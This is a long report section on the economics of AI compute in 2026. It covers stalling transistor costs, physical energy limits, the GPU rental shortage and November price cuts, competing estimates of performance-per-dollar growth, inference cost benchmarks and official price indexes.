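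Shah's figure is a second source of evidence for a stall, this time from a company that buys chips. The cost of a transistor has probably stayed about the same since 2012 for most buyers, though it may have kept falling for longer at Intel. The evidence for a steep rise is weaker, because it rests on Bajarin's private model.

The cost per operation can fall even if the cost per transistor stays flat. Operations per dollar have grown by 49% a year on recent AI chips. But if transistors no longer get cheaper, such gains have to come from more operations per transistor, through less overhead, shorter numbers or faster switching. The first two have limits, as the H100 estimate shows.

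### More researchers and more expensive factories

Even keeping up the old pace takes far more research than it used to. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of chip density as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. They found that doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the work, reported in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), found that output per researcher fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry must double its research staff every ten years to keep density growing at the same speed.

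Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds vastly more density than the first did and can be expected to need more people. This is a fair point about how to describe the researchers' productivity, but it makes little difference to a cost forecast. A buyer wants to know by what percentage costs will fall next year, and each percentage point now takes more research.

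Factories have become more expensive too. Bajarin estimates that the equipment and buildings for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and $28 to $30 billion for the newest generations. A factory running at full output for five years makes three million wafers, so this adds about $5,300 to the cost of each N5 wafer and about $9,700 to each wafer of the newest generations. Manufacturers could once reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment in the next generation, but the latest change in transistor design has made much of the old equipment obsolete.

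Real projects can cost more. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC planned to spend $40 billion in Arizona on capacity for 50,000 wafers a month, split between N5 and the generation after it.

Few companies can afford to make leading-edge chips. The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts a dozen such manufacturers in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. Bajarin argues that without AI the expense would have slowed the industry drastically, because no other market was large enough to pay for it. AI companies accept expensive transistors as long as the finished system earns enough, so their demand keeps new generations of chips coming without making each transistor cheaper.

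### How much room physics leaves

The energy that an operation needs also has a floor. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, and nobody can work out afterwards what both inputs were.

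A practical chip cannot reach this floor. Ho and colleagues estimate that a transistor needs roughly 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably. They also assume that a very good chip must switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. Counting only the energy used for switching, their central estimate of the limit is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

Adding leakage and the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors lowers the estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. The wires matter more as chips shrink, because their capacitance per unit of length hardly changes.

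A 200-fold improvement is between seven and eight doublings. The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the limit in the mid-2040s. Ho and colleagues aim only to be right within a factor of ten, so the date could be anywhere from the mid-2030s to the early 2050s. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the rate Altman gives for AI prices, chips would reach the limit in less than two and a half years.

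An earlier paper, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), estimated that processors of the time used about a thousand times as much energy as Landauer's limit, on the pessimistic assumption that every transistor erases a bit at each tick. It projected that the gap would close in under 18 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, the average since 1946. But Ho and colleagues report that after 2000 the doubling time had already lengthened to 2.7 years. At that rate, the gap would take about 27 years to close.

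The paper describes reversible circuits as one way to get below the floor. These circuits never discard information, so their inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate because using them would require a fundamental redesign of today's chips.

These limits apply to energy and affect cost only indirectly. A chip that could not use any less energy per operation might still become cheaper to make.

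### The record of failed predictions

People have predicted the end of chip progress many times, and designers have usually found a way around the obstacle. In the early 2000s the industry's official roadmap projected that current leakage would become the main use of power in processors by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 study that put leakage at less than 2% of power use. New insulating materials had reduced it, and transistors with a raised, three-dimensional channel gave better control over the current. Holt observes that Moore could see about ten years ahead in 1965, and that the industry could still do so fifty years later.

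Nordhaus's series supports this reply, since costs kept falling through several complete changes of technology, and the decline sped up again after a slow decade. A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated from the previous ten years would have predicted far too slow a decline.

The reply works better against the claim that progress will stop than against the claim that it has slowed. Designers found a way around the end of Dennard scaling, but the cost of CPU computing still fell much more slowly afterwards. Newer solutions also tend to be expensive. In 2016, Holt listed transistors with the gate wrapped all the way around the channel among the possible next steps. TSMC's newest processes use them, which is part of the reason so much existing equipment can't be reused.

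Or-Bach favors stacking layers of circuits on top of each other. Moore made a related suggestion in 1965, that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts in separate packages. Stacking shortens the wires, which saves energy and time. But the manufacturer still has to process the silicon for every layer, so stacking does less to reduce the cost of each transistor.

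## The view that scarcity sets the price of compute

A third group of analysts starts from the price of renting a chip, which rose through most of 2026, and treats compute as a scarce good. Supply expands slowly, so when demand jumps, the rent depends much more on what customers will pay than on what a chip costs to make. Compute can then get more expensive even while chips improve, and an old chip can gain value. SemiAnalysis, which sells price data to investors and helps AI companies find chips to rent, has made a detailed case for this view.

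### How a shortage raises the rent of an old chip

Competition pulls a product's price towards the cost of making it when producers can quickly make more, but nobody can quickly make more AI compute. A new cluster needs processors, memory, servers and a building with enough power. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Until more compute arrives, rents have to rise enough that some customers decide not to rent.

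SemiAnalysis expected that point to be far off. It reasoned that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, most customers will keep paying at much higher prices. But the rent depends on the customers closest to giving up, whose returns may be well below the average.

A shortage of new chips affects old ones too. Renters care about the cost of the work done, so the rent of an old chip has a ceiling:

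highest rent for the old chip = rent of the new chip × (output of the old chip ÷ output of the new chip)

Suppose a new chip does three times as much work an hour as an old one. If the new chip rents for $3 an hour, nobody should pay more than $1 for the old one. If a shortage raises the new chip's rent to $9, the old one is worth up to $3, though it works no faster than before. A renter who can't find a new chip at all may pay even more.

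Open-weight models add to demand for old chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* disputes the common assumption that each Nvidia generation makes the previous one obsolete. It compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Renters can run such a model on older chips. Ornn runs a trading platform for compute, so it benefits from interest in this market.

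### Who rents out chips, and for how long

The sellers are the large cloud companies and the specialist ones, which the industry calls neoclouds. SemiAnalysis divides their business by rental length.

Some customers rent on demand by the hour or sign contracts shorter than three months. Much of the capacity they rent is left over from longer contracts. Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so a rise in demand first shows up as fewer available chips. By February 2026, on-demand H100s had sold out, according to SemiAnalysis's records.

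Contracts account for most compute rentals by value. AI start-ups and smaller developers typically sign for one to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because large buyers also turn to one-year contracts when they run out of capacity. The biggest developers commit for four or five years and rent clusters of 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts is enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

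### How an index is built

Contract prices are private, so anyone building an index must either collect advertised prices, which are easy to find, or persuade buyers and sellers to reveal what they paid. In mid-October 2026, the advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 and the transaction price was $2.74, but the two figures came from different samples. The advertised price was the median of 36 listings from 34 providers. The transaction index covered completed rentals at specialist clouds and gave larger volumes more weight. EconoTimes cautions that the two can't be compared directly, so the gap between them isn't simply a negotiated discount.

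Prices for the same chip can differ far more than that. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s, a Blackwell model, on Amazon's market for spare capacity. Ornn's B200 index was at $2.31 in early March and had not reached $5 by mid-April.

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month for its one-year contract price. It publishes the range that covers the middle half of the answers and checks it against transactions, including some it arranged itself.

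For its composite of on-demand and contract prices, SemiAnalysis counts at most one price per provider each hour and gives the large clouds more weight. It rejects implausible jumps and blends in new survey results gradually. This makes the composite steady but slow to respond when contract prices move quickly.

Joining a composite rental index to a contract price index can create a price change that no customer experienced. The H100 composite was $2.82 in January 2026, and the one-year contract price was $2.35 in March. A chart that switched from one to the other would show rents falling 17% during a severe shortage.

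### The fall after 2023 and the shortage of early 2026

SemiAnalysis gives these hourly prices for an H100:

| Period | Composite | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
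| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Chips were scarce in late 2023, but as supply caught up, the middle of the contract price range fell by 43% in two years, to $1.70. Most observers expected older chips to get even cheaper as Blackwell arrived. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people had asked why anyone needed a price index, since the price of compute would "keep going down forever".

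Instead, the contract price rose 38% in five months, to $2.35. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to open-weight models, image and video generation and, above all, AI agents that carry out long tasks. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter.

Supply also tightened. Memory had become much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters. Others rushed to order hardware before prices rose again, which made the shortage worse. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and a few renewed through 2028.

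The rise was different in other measures. Li put the increase in on-demand prices at specialist clouds at 15% to 20% since January, for the old A100 as well as the H100 and B200. SemiAnalysis's composite hardly moved. Even the March contract price was below the middle of the 2023 range, so a customer who had rented an H100 since 2023 was still paying less than at the start.

### The peaks of autumn and the price cuts of November

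Ornn's index of completed rentals covers the rest of the year:

| Date in 2026 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.03 | $2.31 | |
| Mid-April | $3.15 | $4.95 | |
| September 7 | $4.56 | $6.75 | |
| Peak | about $7.80 | about $9.95 | about $14.30 |
| Around November 24 | $6.53 | $9.07 | $10.87 |

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported the spring prices, including the B200's premium over the older H200. He points out that every major model release since September 2025 came shortly before or during a jump in B200 rental prices. This is consistent with new models driving demand, but developers release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance.

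The H100, on sale since 2022, also became more expensive to rent over the summer. Its rent on Ornn's index rose 22% in a month to $3.28 on September 7 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Rent ranged from the mid-$2 range to more than $3 during that month, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the dates chosen.

Prices peaked in mid-October for the B300, on November 8 for the B200 and on November 11 for the H200, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The peak prices in the table are calculated from the percentage falls in that report. By late November the price of the B300 had fallen 24%, the H200 16% and the B200 about 9%, but the B200 still cost almost four times as much as in early March.

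In the same week, SemiAnalysis told clients it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", according to *AI*, an issue of Parekh's investment newsletter (2026). Its main example was SpaceX, which had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much, so the cut removed the premium smaller customers had paid for scarce chips. It also brought SpaceX's asking price close to Ornn's transaction prices, so some of the drop may reflect that few customers would still pay the old asking price.

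SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current market price. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) notes that SemiAnalysis has not published the report and that neither company has confirmed it.

Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, agreed on November 28 that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer. But he said that tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some significantly, and that SpaceX's average rent per chip was rising, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports.

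Both trends are possible at once. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data, so a developer can't replace one big cluster with many small ones in different buildings, and so spare small clusters would do little to relieve a shortage of large ones. Musk did not give the prices behind his statement, and he has a strong interest in keeping customers confident. Anthropic supplied almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026).

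Other signs from late November were mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a separate series of implied prices, in which the B300 fell in the week to November 28 but the B200, H100 and H200 rose, the H200 by 14.7%. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Brokers told the same outlet, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some AI start-ups had more rented servers than they needed. Customers had also sublet chips in the spring, when capacity was almost impossible to find. The autumn surplus may come partly from start-ups that rented too much when they feared running out.

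### Whether the rise changes the cost trend

An H100 works at the same speed whatever it rents for, so a rise in rent does not by itself show that chips have stopped improving. Higher server prices raised the cost of adding capacity, but for chips already installed, most of the increase in rent went to their owners as profit.

The earlier fall in price is as poor a guide to the cost trend as the recent rise. From late 2023 to October 2025, the H100 contract price fell by about 24% a year. Over the next five months, it rose fast enough to more than double in a year. These changes mostly reflected the end of one shortage and the start of another.

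Rental prices for different lengths of contract offer a better test, because they reveal something about how long buyers and sellers expect a shortage to last. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compares the yearly revenue from a megawatt of AI capacity. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 480 GB300 chips per megawatt, these figures convert to a rough hourly price:

| Length of contract | Revenue per megawatt a year | Per chip-hour |
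|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million | about $9.50 |
| Three years | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |
| For comparison: building cost spread over five years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.05–2.70 |

A customer who needs chips for only a few months pays about four times the building cost, while some five-year customers pay little more than that cost. Providers who accept $4.45 an hour for five years probably do not expect to get $9.50 for most of that time. The comparison is rough because the clusters use different chips and providers also accept less in return for the security of a long contract. Any contracts signed before the shortage would also lower the five-year prices.

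The pattern was less clear in the spring. In April, Silicon Data published a forward curve, a set of prices for chip time at future dates. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper than renting on demand, because some companies would pay extra to secure chips for later. They evidently feared that the shortage would last.

### What a temporary shortage would mean for 2027

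Those who expect the shortage to end point to the growing supply of chips. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The newer chips are also faster, so computing power should grow by more than the 43% increase in shipments. New US rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centers in Southeast Asia, so some of those chips may go to American customers instead.

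Demand may also be weakening in dollar terms. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that AI use has surged, but price cuts have sharply slowed spending on it. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. If developers earn less from each token while paying more for each chip, they depend increasingly on investors, who can change their minds quickly, to cover the difference.

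On this view, rents should fall during 2027, first for small clusters and short rentals. They could fall faster than chips improve over the long run. Suppose a rent of $9 includes $3 of cost and $6 of scarcity premium. If better chips cut the cost of the same work by a third and the premium disappears, the price falls from $9 to $2, or by 78%. Most of that drop would come from the end of the shortage, so there would be no reason to expect a similar one the next year.

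### What a lasting shortage would mean

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects compute to remain scarce, as 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. Patel argues that each new model can do many more useful tasks than the one before, and that the number of these tasks grows faster than the supply of chips. He also says that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about 60-fold a year, but he expects chips to stay scarce because cheaper results make more tasks worth doing.

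Parekh notes that between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. If token prices halved because each token took half as much computation, token use would have to more than double before demand for chips rose. But competition also drove token prices down, so computation per token may have fallen by less than the price, in which case a smaller increase in use would have been enough to raise rents.

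The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further, arguing that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, the price of compute should move towards the value of that work. 新智元's *最大AI黑洞！Anthropic年入1万亿美元后，算力价格狂飙10倍* (2026) describes his scenario, in which Anthropic's revenue reaches $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and compute becomes about ten times as expensive.

The average price of compute equals total spending divided by the amount of compute. If the amount grows 2.5-fold in a year, as AI chip sales recently have, spending must grow 25-fold for the price to rise tenfold. The slowdown that Phillips reports is evidence against such an increase, although a few months of data can't rule out much faster growth once agents can do more kinds of work.

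If scarcity lasts, rents in 2027 should stay near their autumn level or rise further despite record shipments. Five-year contracts should also become more expensive, as providers stop expecting prices to fall. Large connected clusters would be the clearest test, since developers need them to train their biggest models.

The late-November evidence suggests that the shortage is temporary, at least for small clusters, but it covers only a few weeks and much of it concerns one seller. SpaceX's offer of H200s at $5 for early 2027 implies that rents will fall, but that price is still more than twice what Ornn recorded for the same chip in early March.

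Anthropic's decisions about its other SpaceX contracts will provide more evidence. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, once all the capacity is available. Its executives told analysts the arrangement would end by mid-2027, while Musk said the company had told him it would very likely rent much more, according to IT之家. The first fixed terms end in January and March, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so a large block of chips could return to the market by the summer.

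## How fast AI chips improve per dollar

Performance per dollar of purchase price is a better measure of progress in chips than rental prices, which change with scarcity. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 50% a year, faster than most earlier studies found. The rate depends on which years, chips and number formats an analyst includes, and tests that run real models give a much wider range of results.

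### The average dollar spent on chips

Epoch AI calculated its 49% growth rate from 24 chips sold or used by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the combined speed of all the chips sold by the total that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

A chip that sells in large numbers counts for more than one that few companies buy. Speed is measured in bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers they work on. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025.

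A straight line through the logarithms of the 12 quarterly figures rises 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But most of the growth came in one burst. The averages below come from Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data, with an H100 at its 2025 price equal to 1:

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
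| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The average performance per dollar of AI chips grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending went to the same chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. By late 2025 the switch was nearly complete, and the average rose just over 2% in the last quarter.

The period therefore covers little more than one change of generation. A study ending in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress. Calculating the rate from only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. Epoch AI obtained its interval by resampling the 12 quarters, which does not account for how much the result depends on the period chosen. Epoch AI also has to estimate sales, because chip companies do not consistently disclose them.

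A longer comparison also gives a gain of 49% a year. A dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 in 2025 bought about 37 times as much performance as a dollar spent on its P100 in 2016, and the ninth root of 37 is 1.49. Two chips are a small sample, but the comparison spans several generations, so it depends less on when Blackwell arrived.

### Earlier estimates of 30% to 40%

Older studies found slower progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for chips common in AI research and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general, or grew 39% and 32% a year. A 2022 Epoch AI study of 470 GPU models found nearly the same rates, and about 26% a year for the most powerful GPUs.

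Both studies measured speed on 32-bit numbers. Chip designers were by then devoting more of each chip to calculations with shorter numbers, so the studies missed much of the improvement for AI developers. They also counted every chip model once, no matter how few customers bought it.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers grew 62% a year and launch prices grew 15%, so speed per dollar grew 41%. Speed per dollar on 32-bit numbers grew 31% a year. These rates are not adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45% without that adjustment.

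Del Sozzo and colleagues also explain why some other studies show slower growth in speed. Since 2017 Nvidia's chips have contained tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI reports that 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year, and counts the gains from tensor cores on top of that figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that a single series should include both, since AI developers will use tensor cores whenever a chip has them.

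| Study | Chips | Speed measured on | Yearly growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | GPUs in general | 32-bit numbers | 32% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI chips | 32-bit numbers | 39% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center chips | 32-bit numbers | 31%, ordinary dollars |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center chips | 16-bit numbers | 41%, ordinary dollars |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | Any length, weighted by bits | 49% |

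So most of the disagreement is about what to count. For a company that buys chips for AI, the 16-bit and bit-weighted figures are more relevant than the 32-bit ones.

### What shorter numbers do to the figures

The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, because shorter numbers need smaller multipliers. A seller can therefore double the advertised speed by quoting the 8-bit figure.

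Weighting by bits removes this effect:

- 16-bit: 990 × 16 = 15,840
- 8-bit: 1,980 × 8 = 15,840

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a claim of very fast GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for comparing older chips' speed on 16-bit numbers with newer chips' speed on 4-bit numbers. The resulting rate of progress is nearly double their own estimate.

Weighting speed by bit length fully corrects for shorter numbers only when halving their length doubles the speed. Epoch AI found that the H100 is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The numbers are half as long, so the bit-weighted score still rises about 7.5-fold. It makes sense to count that gain because it comes from better circuits for the work AI developers do.

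On the newest chips, the choice of number format affects even the bit-weighted score. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300 is 3.1 times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Its bit-weighted score is 56,000 on 4-bit numbers (14,000 × 4) and 36,000 on 8-bit numbers (4,500 × 8).

This probably affects Epoch AI's estimate. In its data, a GB300 gives about a third more performance per dollar than a GB200, the earlier Blackwell chip. Yet according to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), the two have the same rated 8-bit speed, and the GB300 costs more to own. The likely explanation is the GB300's rated 4-bit speed, which is 1.5 times the GB200's. When Patel and colleagues tested the newer chips, they measured 4-bit speed only 1.1 times as high, perhaps because the software was not yet ready.

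The GB300's performance per dollar would be a third lower if Epoch AI had scored it on 8-bit numbers. Growth between the first and last quarters would fall from 40% to about 31% a year, and the nine-year rate would fall from 49% to about 43%. A buyer whose models work well with 4-bit numbers can expect the higher rates.

### Peak speed and memory

All of these studies use the maximum speed on a chip's specification sheet. Epoch AI reported in 2023 that AI training typically achieves between 20% and 70% of that speed. An operator who moved from the bottom of that range to the top would get 3.5 times as many useful operations per dollar of hardware, equivalent to about three years of progress at 49% a year.

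The shortfall arises partly because chips often wait for data. Reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy because the chip processes all its tokens at once. But to write the answer, the chip must load the model's parameters again for each token, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives from memory, usually limits its speed.

Memory bandwidth per dollar has improved far more slowly than arithmetic per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it grew 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Over a decade, a dollar would buy 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but only 2.1 times as much bandwidth. High-bandwidth memory did little to narrow this gap, because chips that use it also cost more.

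Operators have found ways to do more with the same bandwidth. Shorter numbers help here too, since a 4-bit parameter takes a quarter as long to load as a 16-bit one. Patel and colleagues describe two other methods:

- Spreading one large model over many chips. With 670 billion parameters on 32 chips, each chip loads only about 21 billion, and the group serves many users with a single copy of the model.
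- Letting the model propose several tokens ahead and then check them together. This uses spare arithmetic to save trips to memory. In one test it cut the cost of a million tokens from 25.1 cents to 5.7 cents.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue in *Measuring the AI Economy* that counting operations understates progress because it leaves out the larger memories and faster connections of new chips. That can be true of a system that spreads its work over many chips. But a single chip that spends its time waiting for data from memory gains less than the increase in its rated speed. Specification sheets don't show which effect is larger for a given AI model.

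### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap

In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in Epoch AI's data, Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times as much, and Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's own profit. Part of the gap is therefore due to Nvidia's profit margin rather than to differences in technology.

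Customers who rent chips can see the opposite ranking. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, divided each chip's rental price by its output on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, according to the news site Aigazine. At 30 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $1.06 on an H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e, almost five times as much as on the H100. The test covers only one model, and its result also depends on how well the serving software suited each chip.

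The low prices for Google's and Amazon's chips raise the level of Epoch AI's average but do not explain its growth. Across Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell chips alone, performance per dollar rose from 0.75 to 2.13 on the same scale. That is growth of 46% a year between the first and last quarters, compared with 40% for all 24 chips.

### Tests of cost per token

SemiAnalysis runs the most detailed public test of AI chip performance. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) launched it in October 2025 as *InferenceMAX™*, a benchmark that runs continuously because serving software improves every day and results soon go out of date. Patel and colleagues published an edition in February 2026, under the new name InferenceX, that used nearly 1,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. The benchmark divides the hourly cost of owning a chip by the number of tokens the chip produces per hour.

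On any chip, serving more users at once lowers the cost per token because the chip produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer. A chip's results therefore form a curve, with a different cost for each response speed.

On DeepSeek-R1, Blackwell systems produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper systems when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens a second. The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, since a typical company selling access to this model delivered about 35 tokens a second. That 9.7-fold gain is about four times the gain in peak speed per dollar.

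The extra gain comes partly from fast links among 72 chips, which also account for much of the advantage in Nvidia's own comparison. It also comes partly from number formats, since the best Blackwell results used 4-bit numbers and the Hopper results used 8-bit ones.

Other tests are less favourable to new chips. In the Llama test that Aigazine reports, a million tokens cost between $1.06 and $1.45 across several Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell systems, and the older H100 was the cheapest. Llama 3.3 70B is about a tenth the size of DeepSeek-R1, so it has less need for a large group of connected chips. The test also used rental prices, which include the premium that owners can charge for newer hardware.

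Even within the Blackwell family, newer chips can cost more per token. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports token costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro on long tasks typical of AI agents. At 50 tokens a second, a token cost 47% more on a B300 and 54% more on a GB300 than on the older B200. For shorter tasks at 200 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* shows that the B300 was 34% cheaper than the B200, but the GB200 rack system was 175% more expensive. At such speeds each system serves few users at once, which leaves little work to spread over the rack's 72 chips.

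The ranking of manufacturers also changes with the model and the speed. Three SemiAnalysis pages, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* and SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar*, compare Nvidia's GB300 with AMD's MI355X:

| Model | Response speed | GB300, per million tokens | MI355X, per million tokens |
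|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Slow | $0.181 | $0.516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Medium | $0.494 | $1.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fast | $3.622 | $3.203 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Slow | $0.006 | $0.049 |
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 | Slow | $0.060 | $0.089 |

Running DeepSeek-R1 on a GB300 costs 20 times as much per token at the fastest response speed as at the slowest. Response speed can therefore affect the cost per token more than several years of progress in chips.

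Software also changes costs quickly. In autumn 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* compared current results with those from 30 to 60 days earlier on the same kind of chip. Costs had fallen by 21% to 81% in ten of eleven cases and risen by 7% in the other. Mature chips gain much less. Patel and colleagues found no change in one set of H200 results over four months, because the software was already close to the chip's limit.

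A test comparing two generations of AI chips measures both the chips and the software available for each at the time. A new chip may therefore look worse in its first months than it will a year later, after its software has improved.

One limit of the benchmark is that Nvidia and AMD lend hardware and their engineers help to tune it. The February tests used random text and did not let chips reuse earlier results, as they often can in practice, so real costs may be lower. The hourly costs, such as $1.17 for an H100 and $2.31 for a GB300, come from SemiAnalysis's model of what large cloud companies pay. The autumn results cover only Nvidia and AMD, so they cannot show whether Google's and Amazon's chips are as cheap to use as Epoch AI's figures imply.

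### Price indexes

Statistical agencies publish price indexes that try to hold product quality constant, but none publishes one for AI chips. When three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), assembled public data on AI for *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, they took the cost of chip speed and memory bandwidth from Epoch AI. They also point out that the national accounts have no separate line for AI investment.

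The closest official price index covers all information processing equipment. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment*, it rose 2.5%, from 96.9 in 2024 to 99.3 in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 7.6%. By contrast, Epoch AI found that chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

The official category includes much more than AI chips, so its figure can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. Official methods may also miss improvements in quality. Korinek and McKelvey note that agencies adjust for quality cautiously, and that declines of 20% to 30% a year count as outliers. Epoch AI's rate implies a steeper decline of 33% a year.

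Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, find signs of the same problem in computer-related industries, where consumer price indexes show less inflation than the producer and import price indexes that statisticians use to measure industrial output.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* that no official index captures the falling price of AI capital, and they build an experimental one. Their index covers chips and models together, so it cannot show how the price of hardware alone has changed.

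Private indexes have a different weakness. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* introduces a daily median of advertised server prices, not adjusted for quality. Sellers were asking between $399,999 and $682,000 for a server with eight B300s, a 71% gap that is larger than a typical year's improvement in performance per dollar.

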